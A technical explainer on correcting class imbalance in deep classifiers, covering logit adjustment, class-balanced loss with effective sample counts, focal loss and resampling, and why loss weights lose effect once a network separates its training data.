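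Without tuning, post hoc adjustment beat weight normalisation on all four datasets. On iNaturalist, untuned weight normalisation was much worse than no correction. Tuned weight normalisation was slightly ahead of tuned logit adjustment on ImageNet-LT, so the theoretical advantage of shifting logits over dividing them doesn't always lead to better results.

The adjusted loss beat the untuned post hoc form in every comparison, by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Menon and colleagues expect no difference when the training problem is convex, because the two forms then have the same solution. A deep network has many possible solutions, and adding the offset during training can lead to a different one. The post hoc form has the advantage that one can change τ without retraining.

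Consistency doesn't easily explain another of their results. When they added Cao and colleagues' margin to their own, which makes the loss inconsistent, the balanced error fell from 33.64% to 31.56% on iNaturalist but rose from 48.89% to 51.25% on ImageNet-LT. Consistency is a guarantee for unlimited data, so it doesn't determine which loss is best for a species with a handful of photographs.

These networks learned their features from scratch on the long-tailed data, and their errors are high next to those of a lightly fine-tuned CLIP.

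### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation assumes calibrated probabilities. A single τ can correct logits that are too spread out by the same factor everywhere, but not errors that vary by class or image. The adjusted loss doesn't avoid this problem, since Sanchez Aimar and colleagues found that networks trained with Balanced Softmax were still poorly calibrated. They improved calibration with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup suits logit adjustment because it leaves the class priors unchanged.

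Logit adjustment also requires the training priors, which can usually be found by counting the labels. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (Hong, Yao et al., 2023) studies a case where this isn't enough. Each training image came with several candidate labels, only one of them correct, and the network had to learn which. Even with the true class priors, logit adjustment pushed the predictions too far towards the tail classes, because early in training the network was not yet as biased as the priors implied. Estimating the bias from the network's average output, and updating the estimate as training went on, gave better results.

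For the balanced error, the target priors are equal by definition. Adjusting for the real class priors instead requires knowing them, and Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled data. They correct the predicted probabilities with a first guess at these priors, average the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

In one test, a network was trained on two artificial classes of equal size. When the first class made up only 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%. Correcting the outputs with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true priors. The method relies on the same assumptions as the correction.

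Logit adjustment also requires P(x | y) to be the same in training and deployment. King and Zeng describe how this can fail unnoticed when researchers compare all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of healthy people from the whole country. The patients differ from the comparison group in having cancer and in having sought medical care and found the right specialist. Correcting the priors does not remove the second difference.

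Fisher consistency describes a loss's behaviour with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true posterior. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) points out that Menon and colleagues proved consistency but did not analyse how well the loss generalises from a limited sample. Limited data may matter especially for rare classes, since King and Zeng report that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events even with thousands of observations. Correcting only for the priors would not remove that error.

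### The generalised losses of 2025

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong showed that minimising the logit-adjusted loss with a restricted model may not minimise the balanced error, even with τ = 1. In their example, the rare class has a prior of one in eight, and the model is linear with weight vectors of a fixed length. The best boundary for the balanced error is horizontal, but the model that minimises the logit-adjusted loss has a tilted one.

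Two families of loss replace the negative logarithm in cross-entropy with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the softmax probability of the true class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q goes to 0, this expression becomes the negative logarithm. Larger values of q limit how much a single example can add to the loss, which makes training more robust to wrong labels.

The generalised logit-adjusted loss adds (log π_y)/(1 − q) to each logit. At its minimum, the softmax outputs are proportional to P(y | x) raised to the power 1/(1 − q). This exaggerates the differences between classes and raises the prior to the same power, so a larger offset is needed. With q = 0.5, the offset is twice the usual one, and the loss is still consistent.

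The generalised class-aware loss weights each example by 1/π_y and, instead of adding an offset to the logits, divides them by a constant that depends on the true class, by default the cube root of n_y.

Cortes and colleagues bound how far a classifier's balanced error can be from the best that its model class allows. Let ε be the gap between the loss the classifier reaches and the lowest loss possible, and let π_min be the prior of the rarest class. In the simplest case (q near 0, and a model class that can represent the best solution), the logit-adjusted loss gives a sum of class error rates within √(2ε)/π_min of its minimum. For the class-aware loss, the bound is √(2ε)/√π_min. On CIFAR-10-LT, these bounds are 248√(2ε) and 16√(2ε).

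However, part of this advantage comes from the scale of the loss. The class-aware loss already multiplies every mistake on the rarest class by 1/π_min, so the same mistakes produce a larger ε. If the whole gap comes from the rarest class, the two bounds are roughly equal. The proof of the class-aware bound sets all the dividing constants to 1, whereas the experiments used the cube roots.

These bounds don't show how many training examples are enough. Cortes and colleagues address this with separate margin bounds, which hold with high probability for a training set of a given size but are very loose on long-tailed data. In the bound for the logit-adjusted loss, the average training loss is multiplied by 1/(π_min · log(1 + π_min)), which is about 62,000 for CIFAR-10-LT. The bound limits the sum of ten per-class error rates, which can't exceed 10, so it can be informative only if the average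 training loss is below about 0.0002.

The gains in experiments are modest but fairly steady. Cortes and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 five times with each loss. The table shows their results on long-tailed data with an imbalance ratio of 100, converted from error summed over classes to average error per class.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.5% |
| Logit-adjusted (τ = 1) | 22.3% | 56.2% |
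| Generalised class-aware | 21.9% | 54.0% |
| Generalised logit-adjusted | 20.7% | 53.7% |

At a ratio of 1,000, the class-aware loss outperformed the generalised logit-adjusted loss by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, much less than the variation between runs, and by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100.

The comparison somewhat favours the new losses, because Cortes and colleagues tuned q on held-out data but kept τ at 1 for the ordinary logit-adjusted loss. They also say they thinned out the test sets in the same way as the training sets. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, that would leave one test image for the smallest class, so its measured error could only be 0% or 100%.

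## Class-balanced loss and the effective number of samples

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its class, without adjusting the network's scores. The simplest weight is one over the class's frequency, and class-balanced loss uses a softened version of it.

### Inverse-frequency weighting

Weighting every example of class y by 1/π_y gives all classes the same total weight. On CIFAR-10-LT, the 50 images of the smallest class then count as much in total as the 5,000 images of the largest, so each image of the smallest class counts 100 times as much as an image of the largest.

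Menon and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency minimises the balanced error, as logit adjustment does. In the Gaussian example, weighting each rare point 19 times as heavily as a common one multiplies the predicted odds of the rare class by 19. At t = 0.5, the best prediction therefore rises from 18% to 80%, the probability that a point there would be rare if the classes were equally common.

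Mao (2025) states in *Balancing the Scales* that cost-sensitive methods, including reweighting, are not Bayes-consistent. This is true for the ordinary error rate, because the weights move the boundary away from the most accurate position, but it doesn't contradict the result for the balanced error.

Inverse-frequency weighting has performed poorly on large datasets, however. Cui and colleagues cite two earlier projects that instead weighted by one over the square root of the frequency, which reduces a weight ratio from 100 to 10. One likely problem is noise. A batch of 128 images from CIFAR-10-LT contains half an image of the smallest class on average, and about 60% of batches contain none. When such an image appears, it affects the update 100 times as much as an equally difficult image of the largest class, even if its label is wrong. The weights also lose much of their effect once a network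 fits all its training data.

### Counting examples that overlap

Cui and colleagues argued that the amount a network can learn from a class grows more slowly than the number of examples in it. The 5,000th photograph of a dog probably resembles one of the first 4,999, so it adds less than the 50th did. They therefore replaced the count with an effective number of samples.

"Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples" models all possible images of a class as a region of volume V. Each training image covers a patch of volume 1, which includes its near-duplicates and the cropped or flipped copies made during training. To simplify the mathematics, the paper assumes that a new patch falls either entirely inside the area already covered or entirely outside it. The effective number E_n is the expected volume covered by n images.

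The first image covers a volume of 1, so E_1 = 1. When the nth image arrives, the covered volume is E_{n−1} on average. The new image falls inside it with probability E_{n−1}/V and adds nothing. Otherwise it adds 1. Therefore

E_n = E_{n−1} + 1 − E_{n−1}/V = 1 + β·E_{n−1}, where β = (V − 1)/V

The formula to prove is E_n = (1 − β^n)/(1 − β). It holds for n = 1, where both sides equal 1. If it holds for n − 1, then

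E_n = 1 + β·(1 − β^{n−1})/(1 − β) = (1 − β + β − β^n)/(1 − β) = (1 − β^n)/(1 − β)

so it holds for every n.

The same formula gives the expected number of different stickers in an album of V after n random purchases. Cui and colleagues interpret V as the number of unique prototypes in a class. The jth image adds β^{j−1} to the effective number, which approaches V = 1/(1 − β) as the class grows. With β = 0.9, there are ten prototypes, and the second image adds 0.9, the tenth adds 0.39 and the fiftieth adds less than 0.01.

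### From effective numbers to weights

Class-balanced loss multiplies the loss of each example by one over the effective number of its class:

class-balanced loss = (1 − β)/(1 − β^{n_y}) · loss

When β = 0, every class has an effective number of 1, so there is no reweighting. As β approaches 1, the effective number approaches n and the weights approach inverse class frequencies. The table gives the effective numbers of the largest and smallest classes in the two long-tailed CIFAR datasets, at an imbalance ratio of 100. The "weight ratio" is the weight of the smallest class divided by that of the largest.

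| β | V | CIFAR-10-LT: 5,000 images | 50 images | Weight ratio | CIFAR-100-LT: 500 images | 5 images | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 10 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 39.5 | 2.5 | 99 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 993 | 48.8 | 20 | 394 | 5.0 | 79 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 3,935 | 49.9 | 79 | 488 | 5.0 | 98 |
| Inverse frequency | – | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5 | 100 |

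The same β can therefore reweight classes mildly on one dataset and severely on another. With β = 0.999, the smallest class gets 20 times the weight of the largest on CIFAR-10-LT and 79 times on CIFAR-100-LT.

Cui and colleagues also rescale the weights to sum to the number of classes. On CIFAR-10-LT with β = 0.9999, the largest class then has a weight of 0.05 and the smallest a weight of 4.0. With β = 0.999, the weights are 0.18 and 3.7, so the softer weighting mostly raises the weight of the largest class. The rescaling is meant to keep the total loss at roughly the same scale, but most images belong to classes with small weights, so the average weight per image is only 0.17 with β = 0.9999. Under SGD, this has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which complicates comparisons with unweighted training.

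Class-balanced loss is designed to correct only part of the imbalance, so it is not Fisher consistent for the balanced error except in the limit β → 1. Weighting has the same effect as changing the class priors. With β = 0.999, the prior odds between the largest and smallest classes of CIFAR-10-LT fall from 100:1 to about 5:1. Logit adjustment with τ = 0.65 would have roughly the same effect on this pair of classes.

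### Focal loss and resampling

Focal loss also multiplies each example's loss by a weight, but the weight depends on how difficult the example is for the network. If p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, the weight is (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a setting, often 2. A lynx photograph with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.0025, while a deer photograph with p = 0.1 gets 0.81. The deer photograph therefore gets more weight, however rare lynx are. Focal loss became popular in object detection, where most of an image is easily recognised background.

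Rare classes tend to have higher losses, so focal loss indirectly gives them more weight. However, Cui and colleagues point out that an example's difficulty has no direct connection to the number of examples in its class, and that emphasising difficult examples also emphasises mislabelled ones. In their tests on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, focal loss alone hardly changed the error (29.6% to 30.4%, depending on γ, against 29.6% for ordinary cross-entropy). Multiplying the focal weight by the class-balanced weight gives class-balanced focal loss.

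*Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning* (Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues, 2026) combines difficulty and class frequency in a single weight, (e − f)^{ω−p}. Here ω is a setting, p is again the network's confidence in the true class, and f is the class's share of the data. 1 − f replaces f once p reaches ω. On a dataset with many classes, f is tiny for all of them, so the weight depends almost entirely on difficulty. In ImageNet-LT, for example, the largest class has about 1.1% of the images, and at equal confidence its weight is within 1% of the smallest class's.

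Resampling changes how often the network sees each example. If every batch is the whole training set, repeating an image ten times is the same as giving it a weight of ten. With small batches, oversampling puts rare images into every batch, whereas weighting makes the occasional rare image count heavily. Cui and colleagues preferred weighting because oversampling slows training and encourages overfitting, while undersampling discards common-class images that the network may need to learn good features. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) points out that weighting and resampling are both limited to the rare examples that were collected.

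Whether weighting or undersampling works better can depend on the size of the dataset. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) balances groups of very unequal size. On Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, undersampling would have left only about a hundred images per group, so the method uses weights. On CelebA, a set of 162,770 photographs of celebrities, large weights made training unstable, but even the rarest group was big enough for undersampling. On two datasets with many images but very small rare groups, neither worked well, so the method brings every group towards an intermediate size.

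### Results from 2019

Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR with ordinary cross-entropy, sigmoid cross-entropy (which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class), and focal loss with three values of γ. They combined each of the five losses with four values of β, from 0.9 to 0.9999. The table compares the errors of ordinary cross-entropy and the best class-balanced combination.

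| Imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: class-balanced | Best β | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | CIFAR-100: class-balanced | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34.3% | 31.1% | 0.9999 | 65.2% | 63.8% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 29.6% | 25.4% | 0.9999 | 61.7% | 60.4% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25.2% | 20.7% | 0.9999 | 56.2% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 17.8% | 15.6% | 0.9999 | 48.9% | 47.4% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 13.6% | 12.5% | 0.9999 | 44.3% | 42.0% | 0.999 |

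Class-balanced loss lowers error relative to cross-entropy by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100. These gains are somewhat inflated, because each class-balanced figure is the lowest error among 20 combinations, while the cross-entropy figure comes from one. On CIFAR-10 the best β was always the largest value tested, which gives weights close to inverse class frequency, so those results provide little evidence that softening the weights helps.

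The CIFAR-100 results support using weights less steep than inverse frequency, because even these milder class-balanced weights raised the error when β was close to 1. At an imbalance ratio of 100, ordinary cross-entropy had an error of 61.7%. Class-balanced weights with β = 0.9 or 0.99 changed this by less than 0.3 percentage points, but β = 0.999 raised it to 67.3%. At a ratio of 200, β = 0.9999 raised the error from 65.2% to 74.5%.

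On larger datasets, Cui and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with class-balanced focal loss, using β = 0.999 and γ = 0.5. With a ResNet-50, class-balanced focal loss reduced the error from 45.4% to 41.9% on iNaturalist 2017, from 42.9% to 38.9% on iNaturalist 2018, and from 23.9% to 22.7% on the full ImageNet. The iNaturalist 2018 result nearly matched that of a ResNet-152 trained with cross-entropy, which had an error of 38.6%.

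The comparison doesn't include focal loss without the class weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed. The ImageNet result suggests that other changes mattered. ImageNet's largest class has only 1.78 times as many images as its smallest, so the weights differ by less than that factor, yet the error fell by 1.2 points. The focal runs also used a learning rate two to four times as high.

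More recent results are mixed. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Dong and Zhong, 2026) compared six losses on single-cell data, and class-balanced loss had the best average rank. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance*, Eser, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) found that it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 39.4% on Places-LT but lowered it from 34.0% to 33.5% on ImageNet-LT. When they applied the weights only in a second stage of training, class-balanced loss reached 39.3% on ImageNet-LT and 40.4% on Places-LT. Plain inverse-frequency weights did about as well in that stage, at 39.4% and 40.7%. The effective number may therefore matter mainly when the weights are applied from the start of training.

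### One β for every class

In the covering model, V is a property of each class, so each class should have its own β. A class of near-identical road signs has far fewer prototypes than a class of dogs. Suppose two classes have 100 images each, but one has 50 prototypes and the other 10,000. Their effective numbers are 43 and 99.5, so the first should get more than twice the weight of the second. Cui and colleagues acknowledged this, but they had no good way to estimate V for each class, so they used one value for the whole dataset. A class's weight then depends only on how many examples it has.

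"Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples" explains the smaller β on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 by its narrower classes, which should have fewer prototypes. But the best β on CIFAR-100 also changed with the imbalance ratio, from 0.9 at a ratio of 200 to 0.999 at a ratio of 10. Discarding training images doesn't change how many prototypes a class has, so the best β should have stayed the same. Instead, it rose with the size of the smallest class, which grows from 2 images to 50 over that range. The implied number of prototypes is also implausible, since β = 0.9 means that a class has only ten distinct images to learn from.

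A simpler explanation is that steep weights are harmful when the heavily weighted classes have only a few images, and a smaller β makes the weights less steep. The evidence is only suggestive, because some of the differences are tiny. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, the error was 42.01% with β = 0.999 and 42.07% with β = 0.9999. In practice, it is better to tune β than to treat it as a measurement of the data.

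### Replacing the count

Wu and Li, in *Revisiting the Effective Number Theory for Imbalanced Learning*, question whether a class's weight should depend on the volume it covers. They consider two classes spread evenly over two discs of different sizes and separated by the most accurate straight line. If the points are equally dense in both discs, the class in the larger disc has the higher accuracy, so giving it a lower weight makes sense. If the classes have equal numbers of points, the class in the larger disc is spread more thinly and has the lower accuracy, so it needs the higher weight. A rule based on volume would still give it the lower one.

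They conclude that the weight should also depend on scatter, which they measure as the variance of a class's features in the direction that separates it from another class. Variance in other directions doesn't make the classes harder to tell apart.

Their second objection is that the covering model treats each class in isolation. If a new image falls in territory that another class also occupies, it may add nothing useful. Let q be the probability of this for an image that isn't already covered. The effective number becomes

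E_n = (1 − q) · (1 − β′^n)/(1 − β′), where β′ = β + (1 − β)·q

With β = 0.99 and 50 images, the original formula gives 39.5, while the new one gives 22 if q is one half. Wu and Li estimate q for each image as one minus the probability the network gives its true class. Their weight therefore rises when the network is unsure of an image, much as in focal loss, and it shares focal loss's weakness with wrong labels. To handle this, they use the class's average probability for images whose own probability is below 0.2.

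In *AREA*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) object to the assumption that a new image is either entirely redundant or entirely new, because images can partly overlap. Two apples, for example, may share a shape but differ in colour. They replace the effective number of samples with the effective area, which uses the correlations between the feature vectors of a class's images. The average of n independent feature vectors, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n, and correlations between the vectors change that variance. The effective area is the number of independent images that would give the same variance. It equals one over the average correlation, counting each image's correlation of 1 with itself. For two images with correlation ρ, it is 2/(1 + ρ), which gives 1.33 if ρ = 0.5, 2 if ρ = 0 and 4 if ρ = −0.5. The effective area is close to the effective sample size used in statistics,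 from which Cui and colleagues had distinguished their own quantity.

On CIFAR-100-LT, the effective area changes the counts very little. The 415 beaver images, which have varied backgrounds and poses, have an area of 452, and the 179 clock images have an area of 173. Chen and colleagues calculate the area batch by batch, and a class with a single image in a batch gets an area of 1, so the smallest classes keep almost exactly their original counts. Chen and colleagues still report better results than other reweighting methods on four long-tailed datasets. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *E2IGB*, propose another effective number that accounts for redundant images, and report gains on rare categories in classification and object detection.

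Eser and colleagues weight each class by its intrinsic dimension d instead of its number of examples. This dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the class's images vary. They argue that the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows like (1/ε)^d, so classes with a higher d need more emphasis. They estimate d once from the training images, without training a network.

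The table gives their accuracies on the two CIFAR datasets at an imbalance ratio of 100. All the weighted methods apply their weights in a second stage of training.

| Weights | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 71.6% | 38.9% |
| Class-balanced focal loss | 74.4% | 38.0% |
| Inverse frequency | 74.7% | 41.1% |
| Intrinsic dimension | 76.4% | 41.7% |
| Intrinsic dimension, shuffled among classes | 71.5% | 38.8% |

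Weights based on each class's intrinsic dimension, which ignore how many images the class has, did better than weights based on that number. Shuffling the weights across classes removed the gain, so it came from giving each class the right weight. The advantage was smaller on larger datasets. In the second stage, intrinsic dimension was better than inverse frequency by 0.4 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.2 on Places-LT. On Places-LT, class-balanced focal loss was slightly better than both.

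Eser and colleagues also ran tests on an existing dataset of 20 equally sized classes, ten from CIFAR-10 and ten of digits photographed on house numbers. Weights based on class counts have no effect here because they are the same for every class. The digits have a much lower intrinsic dimension than the CIFAR-10 classes. With 100 images per class, sampling that gradually shifted towards the high-dimensional classes raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.3%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

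The estimate of intrinsic dimension is least reliable for the smallest classes, and a class with one image has no estimate. Pulling the estimates for small classes towards the average of all classes raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 41.7% to 42.1%. Switching to inverse-frequency weights for classes with uncertain estimates lowered accuracy to 40.2%.

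## Why loss weights lose their effect when a network fits its training data

With unlimited data, weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency minimises the balanced error. But a large network can often classify every example in a finite training set correctly. Loss weights then affect how quickly a linear classifier learns, but not where its boundary ends up if training continues for long enough. The effect of the offsets in the logit-adjusted loss fades in the same way. Both corrections still improve results on long-tailed benchmarks, so the networks in those experiments must stop training well before they reach this limit.

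### The argument in steps

A linear classifier for two classes has the score f(x) = w·x + b, where a positive score means "rare". Let m be an example's score in favour of its true class: f(x) for a rare example and −f(x) for a common one. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^{−m}). Suppose the training data are separable.

1. Some w and b make m positive for every example. Doubling both doubles every m and lowers every loss. The loss can therefore approach zero but has no minimum at any finite w, and gradient descent keeps making w longer.
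2. Making w and b larger in proportion doesn't change any prediction, because only the sign of f(x) matters. The boundary depends on the direction of w and on the ratio of b to the length of w.
3. When m is large, the loss is almost exactly e^{−m}. For an example at distance d from the boundary, m is d times the length of w. If w has length 10, an example at distance 1 has about 150 times the loss of one at distance 1.5. If w has length 20, it has 22,000 times the loss. The nearest examples soon supply nearly all of the gradient, which pushes the boundary as far from them as possible. This is the maximum-margin boundary.
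4. A loss weight ω multiplies an example's loss by a constant, which has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by log ω divided by the length of w. As w grows, this shift shrinks to zero.

The maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the nearest examples are. Giving one of them a weight of 100, or adding 99 copies of it, doesn't move the boundary.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on separable data turns a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary, but extremely slowly, because the length of the weight vector w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

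The argument holds only if the classes are separable. The two Gaussian classes in the plane overlap, so no line classifies every point correctly. The loss therefore has a finite minimum, and a weight of 19 on the rare points moves the boundary permanently.

### An example on a line

Suppose 100 common points sit at −1 on a line and one rare point sits at +1. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0. The table shows where three losses put the boundary at given values of the slope w, with b at its best value for each slope.

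| Slope w | Cross-entropy | Rare point weighted by 100 | Logit-adjusted loss (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 20 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 100 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

Cross-entropy puts the boundary closer to the rare point and the logit-adjusted loss puts it closer to the common ones, but both boundaries drift towards 0 as training continues. The offsets fade because adding a constant to an exponent multiplies the loss by a constant, just as a loss weight does. The drift is slow, because raising the slope from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10.

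In this example the final boundary treats both classes fairly, but it usually doesn't when the data has many dimensions. In Lyu and colleagues' simulation, the maximum-margin boundary misclassified 25% of new rare points and 3% of new common ones. If loss weights can't move a classifier away from that boundary, they can't correct this gap.

### Cats and dogs for 1,000 epochs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether loss weights also lose their effect in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, for 1,000 epochs without regularisation. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, with nine random starts for each, and measured the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs. Early in training, this share depended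 strongly on the loss weights, but by the end it had no clear relationship to them.

The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same loss weights but different random starts. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine random starts.

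Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels so that the true cat and dog classes would overlap. One could object that weights should not change the best classifier without this overlap, because the classes were balanced and no photograph belonged to both. After the flips, the network could still fit every training label, and the weights still had little effect.

They also made imbalanced training sets by discarding some of the cats or dogs. The networks then labelled too many test images as the larger class, and weighting the loss by the inverse of the class ratio did not correct this. Discarding images can change which examples lie nearest the boundary, but weighting the loss does not add or remove any examples.

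The pattern was the same for text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, when the weights still have a clear effect.

### What restores the effect

In the cats-and-dogs experiment, L2 regularisation (weight decay) restored part of the loss weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step, did not. This fits the argument, because an L2 penalty stops w from growing and dropout doesn't.

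In the example on the line, adding a penalty of 0.001·w² to the summed cross-entropy loss stops the slope from growing past about 7.2, and the boundary stays at +0.32 however long training continues. With a penalty 100 times smaller, the slope reaches 11.4 and the boundary stays at +0.20. The boundary's position therefore depends on the size of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence because it leaves no principled way to choose a penalty that makes a given set of loss weights work as intended.

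Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, also helped preserve the effect of loss weights. A ResNet with batch normalisation still responded to the loss weights after 1,000 epochs, but the effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. They could not explain why, because the last-layer weights of the normalised networks still grew large.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated much of this work, training for 500 epochs with weights from 1:128 to 128:1 and three random starts. The share of test images that the network labelled as dogs converged to one half for every weighting by about epoch 230. As before, L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect on balanced data, and dropout did not.

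The replication gave less consistent results on imbalanced data. With up to 16 times as many images of one animal as of the other, weighting had no effect on the convolutional network, and adding L2 regularisation did not help. Vo suspects that the different training set sizes may be responsible. However, on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents with a class ratio of 10 to 1, weighting still helped a small network after 10,000 epochs, even though the network had separated the classes. Slow convergence could explain this, but Vo did not test that explanation.

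### How weights change the speed of training

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of the argument that includes the loss weights. For a linear classifier on separable data, the gap between the direction of w after t steps and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

(log n + D + M) / (κ · log t)

Here n is the number of training examples, κ is the largest possible margin, and M limits how extreme the loss weights can be. D measures how far the loss weights are from those that the maximum-margin solution gives to its nearest examples. The loss weights affect the numerator but not the denominator, so the gap goes to zero whatever the weights are.

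Training approaches its end state faster when the loss weights are larger for the examples nearest the decision boundary, which are the hardest to classify. When Xu and colleagues trained a second, small model to choose the weights, it first gave these examples larger weights and later moved towards giving every example the same weight.

Xu and colleagues showed that when only part of the data is separable, the solution on the non-separable part still depends on the loss weights and acts like an intercept that shifts the decision boundary.

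The result for deep networks is weaker. It covers networks without bias terms, trained with an L2 penalty that shrinks towards zero. For these networks, the margin tends to the same value for any bounded loss weights. Equal margins don't guarantee equal predictions, because two networks can have the same margin and different boundaries.

### Multiplying the logits

In step 3, the example's distance is multiplied by the length of w, while weights and offsets only contribute constants. A factor that multiplies the logit would therefore grow in influence along with w. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined all three kinds of correction in one formula, the vector-scaling loss:

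loss = −ω_y · log [ e^{s_y·f_y(x) + ι_y} / Σ_{y′} e^{s_{y′}·f_{y′}(x) + ι_{y′}} ]

Each class has a weight ω_y, an additive term ι_y and a multiplicative factor s_y. Setting ω_y = s_y = 1 and ι_y = τ·log π_y gives the logit-adjusted loss, while setting ι_y = 0 and s_y = 1 gives ordinary reweighting.

Their theorem concerns two classes, separable data and a linear model without the constant b. As w grows, ω and ι have no effect on the final boundary. The factors s determine the ratio of the two margins, which is

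rare margin / common margin = s_common / s_rare

The rare class therefore needs the smaller factor to get a wider margin. In the example on the line, a factor of 1/2 for the rare point and 1 for the common points makes the rare margin twice as wide as the common one. The boundary moves to −1/3 and stays there.

Kini and colleagues checked this on 100 artificial examples, 10% of them from the rare class, using models with up to 300 features. With about 45 features, the model could separate the training data. Beyond that point, long training with the logit-adjusted loss gave the same balanced error as the maximum-margin classifier, while the multiplicative loss gave a lower error.

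The multiplicative factors, however, make the initial drop in rare-class recall worse. While all the scores are still zero, the gradient is the same as if s_y were a loss weight. The rare class has the smaller factor, so the first steps give it less weight than plain cross-entropy does. Kini and colleagues set s_y to the class's size divided by the largest class's size, raised to a small power. With a power of 0.15, the smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT has a factor of 0.5, so training starts as if each of its images counted half.

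Additive terms can offset this early harm, and the multiplicative factors dominate late in training. Kini and colleagues therefore recommend using both. The table shows their accuracies on balanced test sets after training on data with an imbalance ratio of 100. In the "step" datasets, half of the classes are full size and the other half are all reduced to the same smaller size.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
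|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 72.6% | 67.3% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| Additive terms (best τ) | 80.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Multiplicative factors (best power) | 79.6% | 73.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Both (vector-scaling) | 80.8% | 79.1% | 43.5% | 46.5% |

The combination beats additive terms alone by less than a point. It includes additive terms alone and multiplicative factors alone as special cases, and Kini and colleagues tuned every setting on the test images, so it was very unlikely to score lower than either. More surprisingly, additive terms did better than multiplicative factors on all four datasets, although the theorem implies that additive terms eventually have no effect.

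### When rebalancing only moves the threshold

Most classifiers do have a constant b. For a linear model with two classes, Lyu and colleagues proved that this makes margin rebalancing much simpler. Let r be the ratio of the rare class's margin to the common class's, and let κ be the margin when the two are equal. If b can take any value at no cost, the best classifier for a ratio of r has exactly the same w as the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, and only b changes:

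b(r) = b(1) + κ · (r − 1)/(r + 1)

In the example on the line, κ is 1, and a ratio of r = 2 raises b by 1/3. However large r becomes, b never rises by more than κ, because a rise of κ would bring the boundary to the nearest common points.

In Lyu and colleagues' simulation, κ is 0.94, so by this formula a ratio of about 4.4 would put the boundary midway between the classes. Adding a constant to a trained classifier's scores gives the same boundary without retraining.

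Post hoc logit adjustment also adds a constant, but the constant has to grow with the slope w. In the example on the line, moving the boundary from the cross-entropy position to −1/3 requires a τ of about 2 when w is 20 and almost 8 when w is 100. A fixed τ of 1 corrects less and less of the margin as training continues and w grows.

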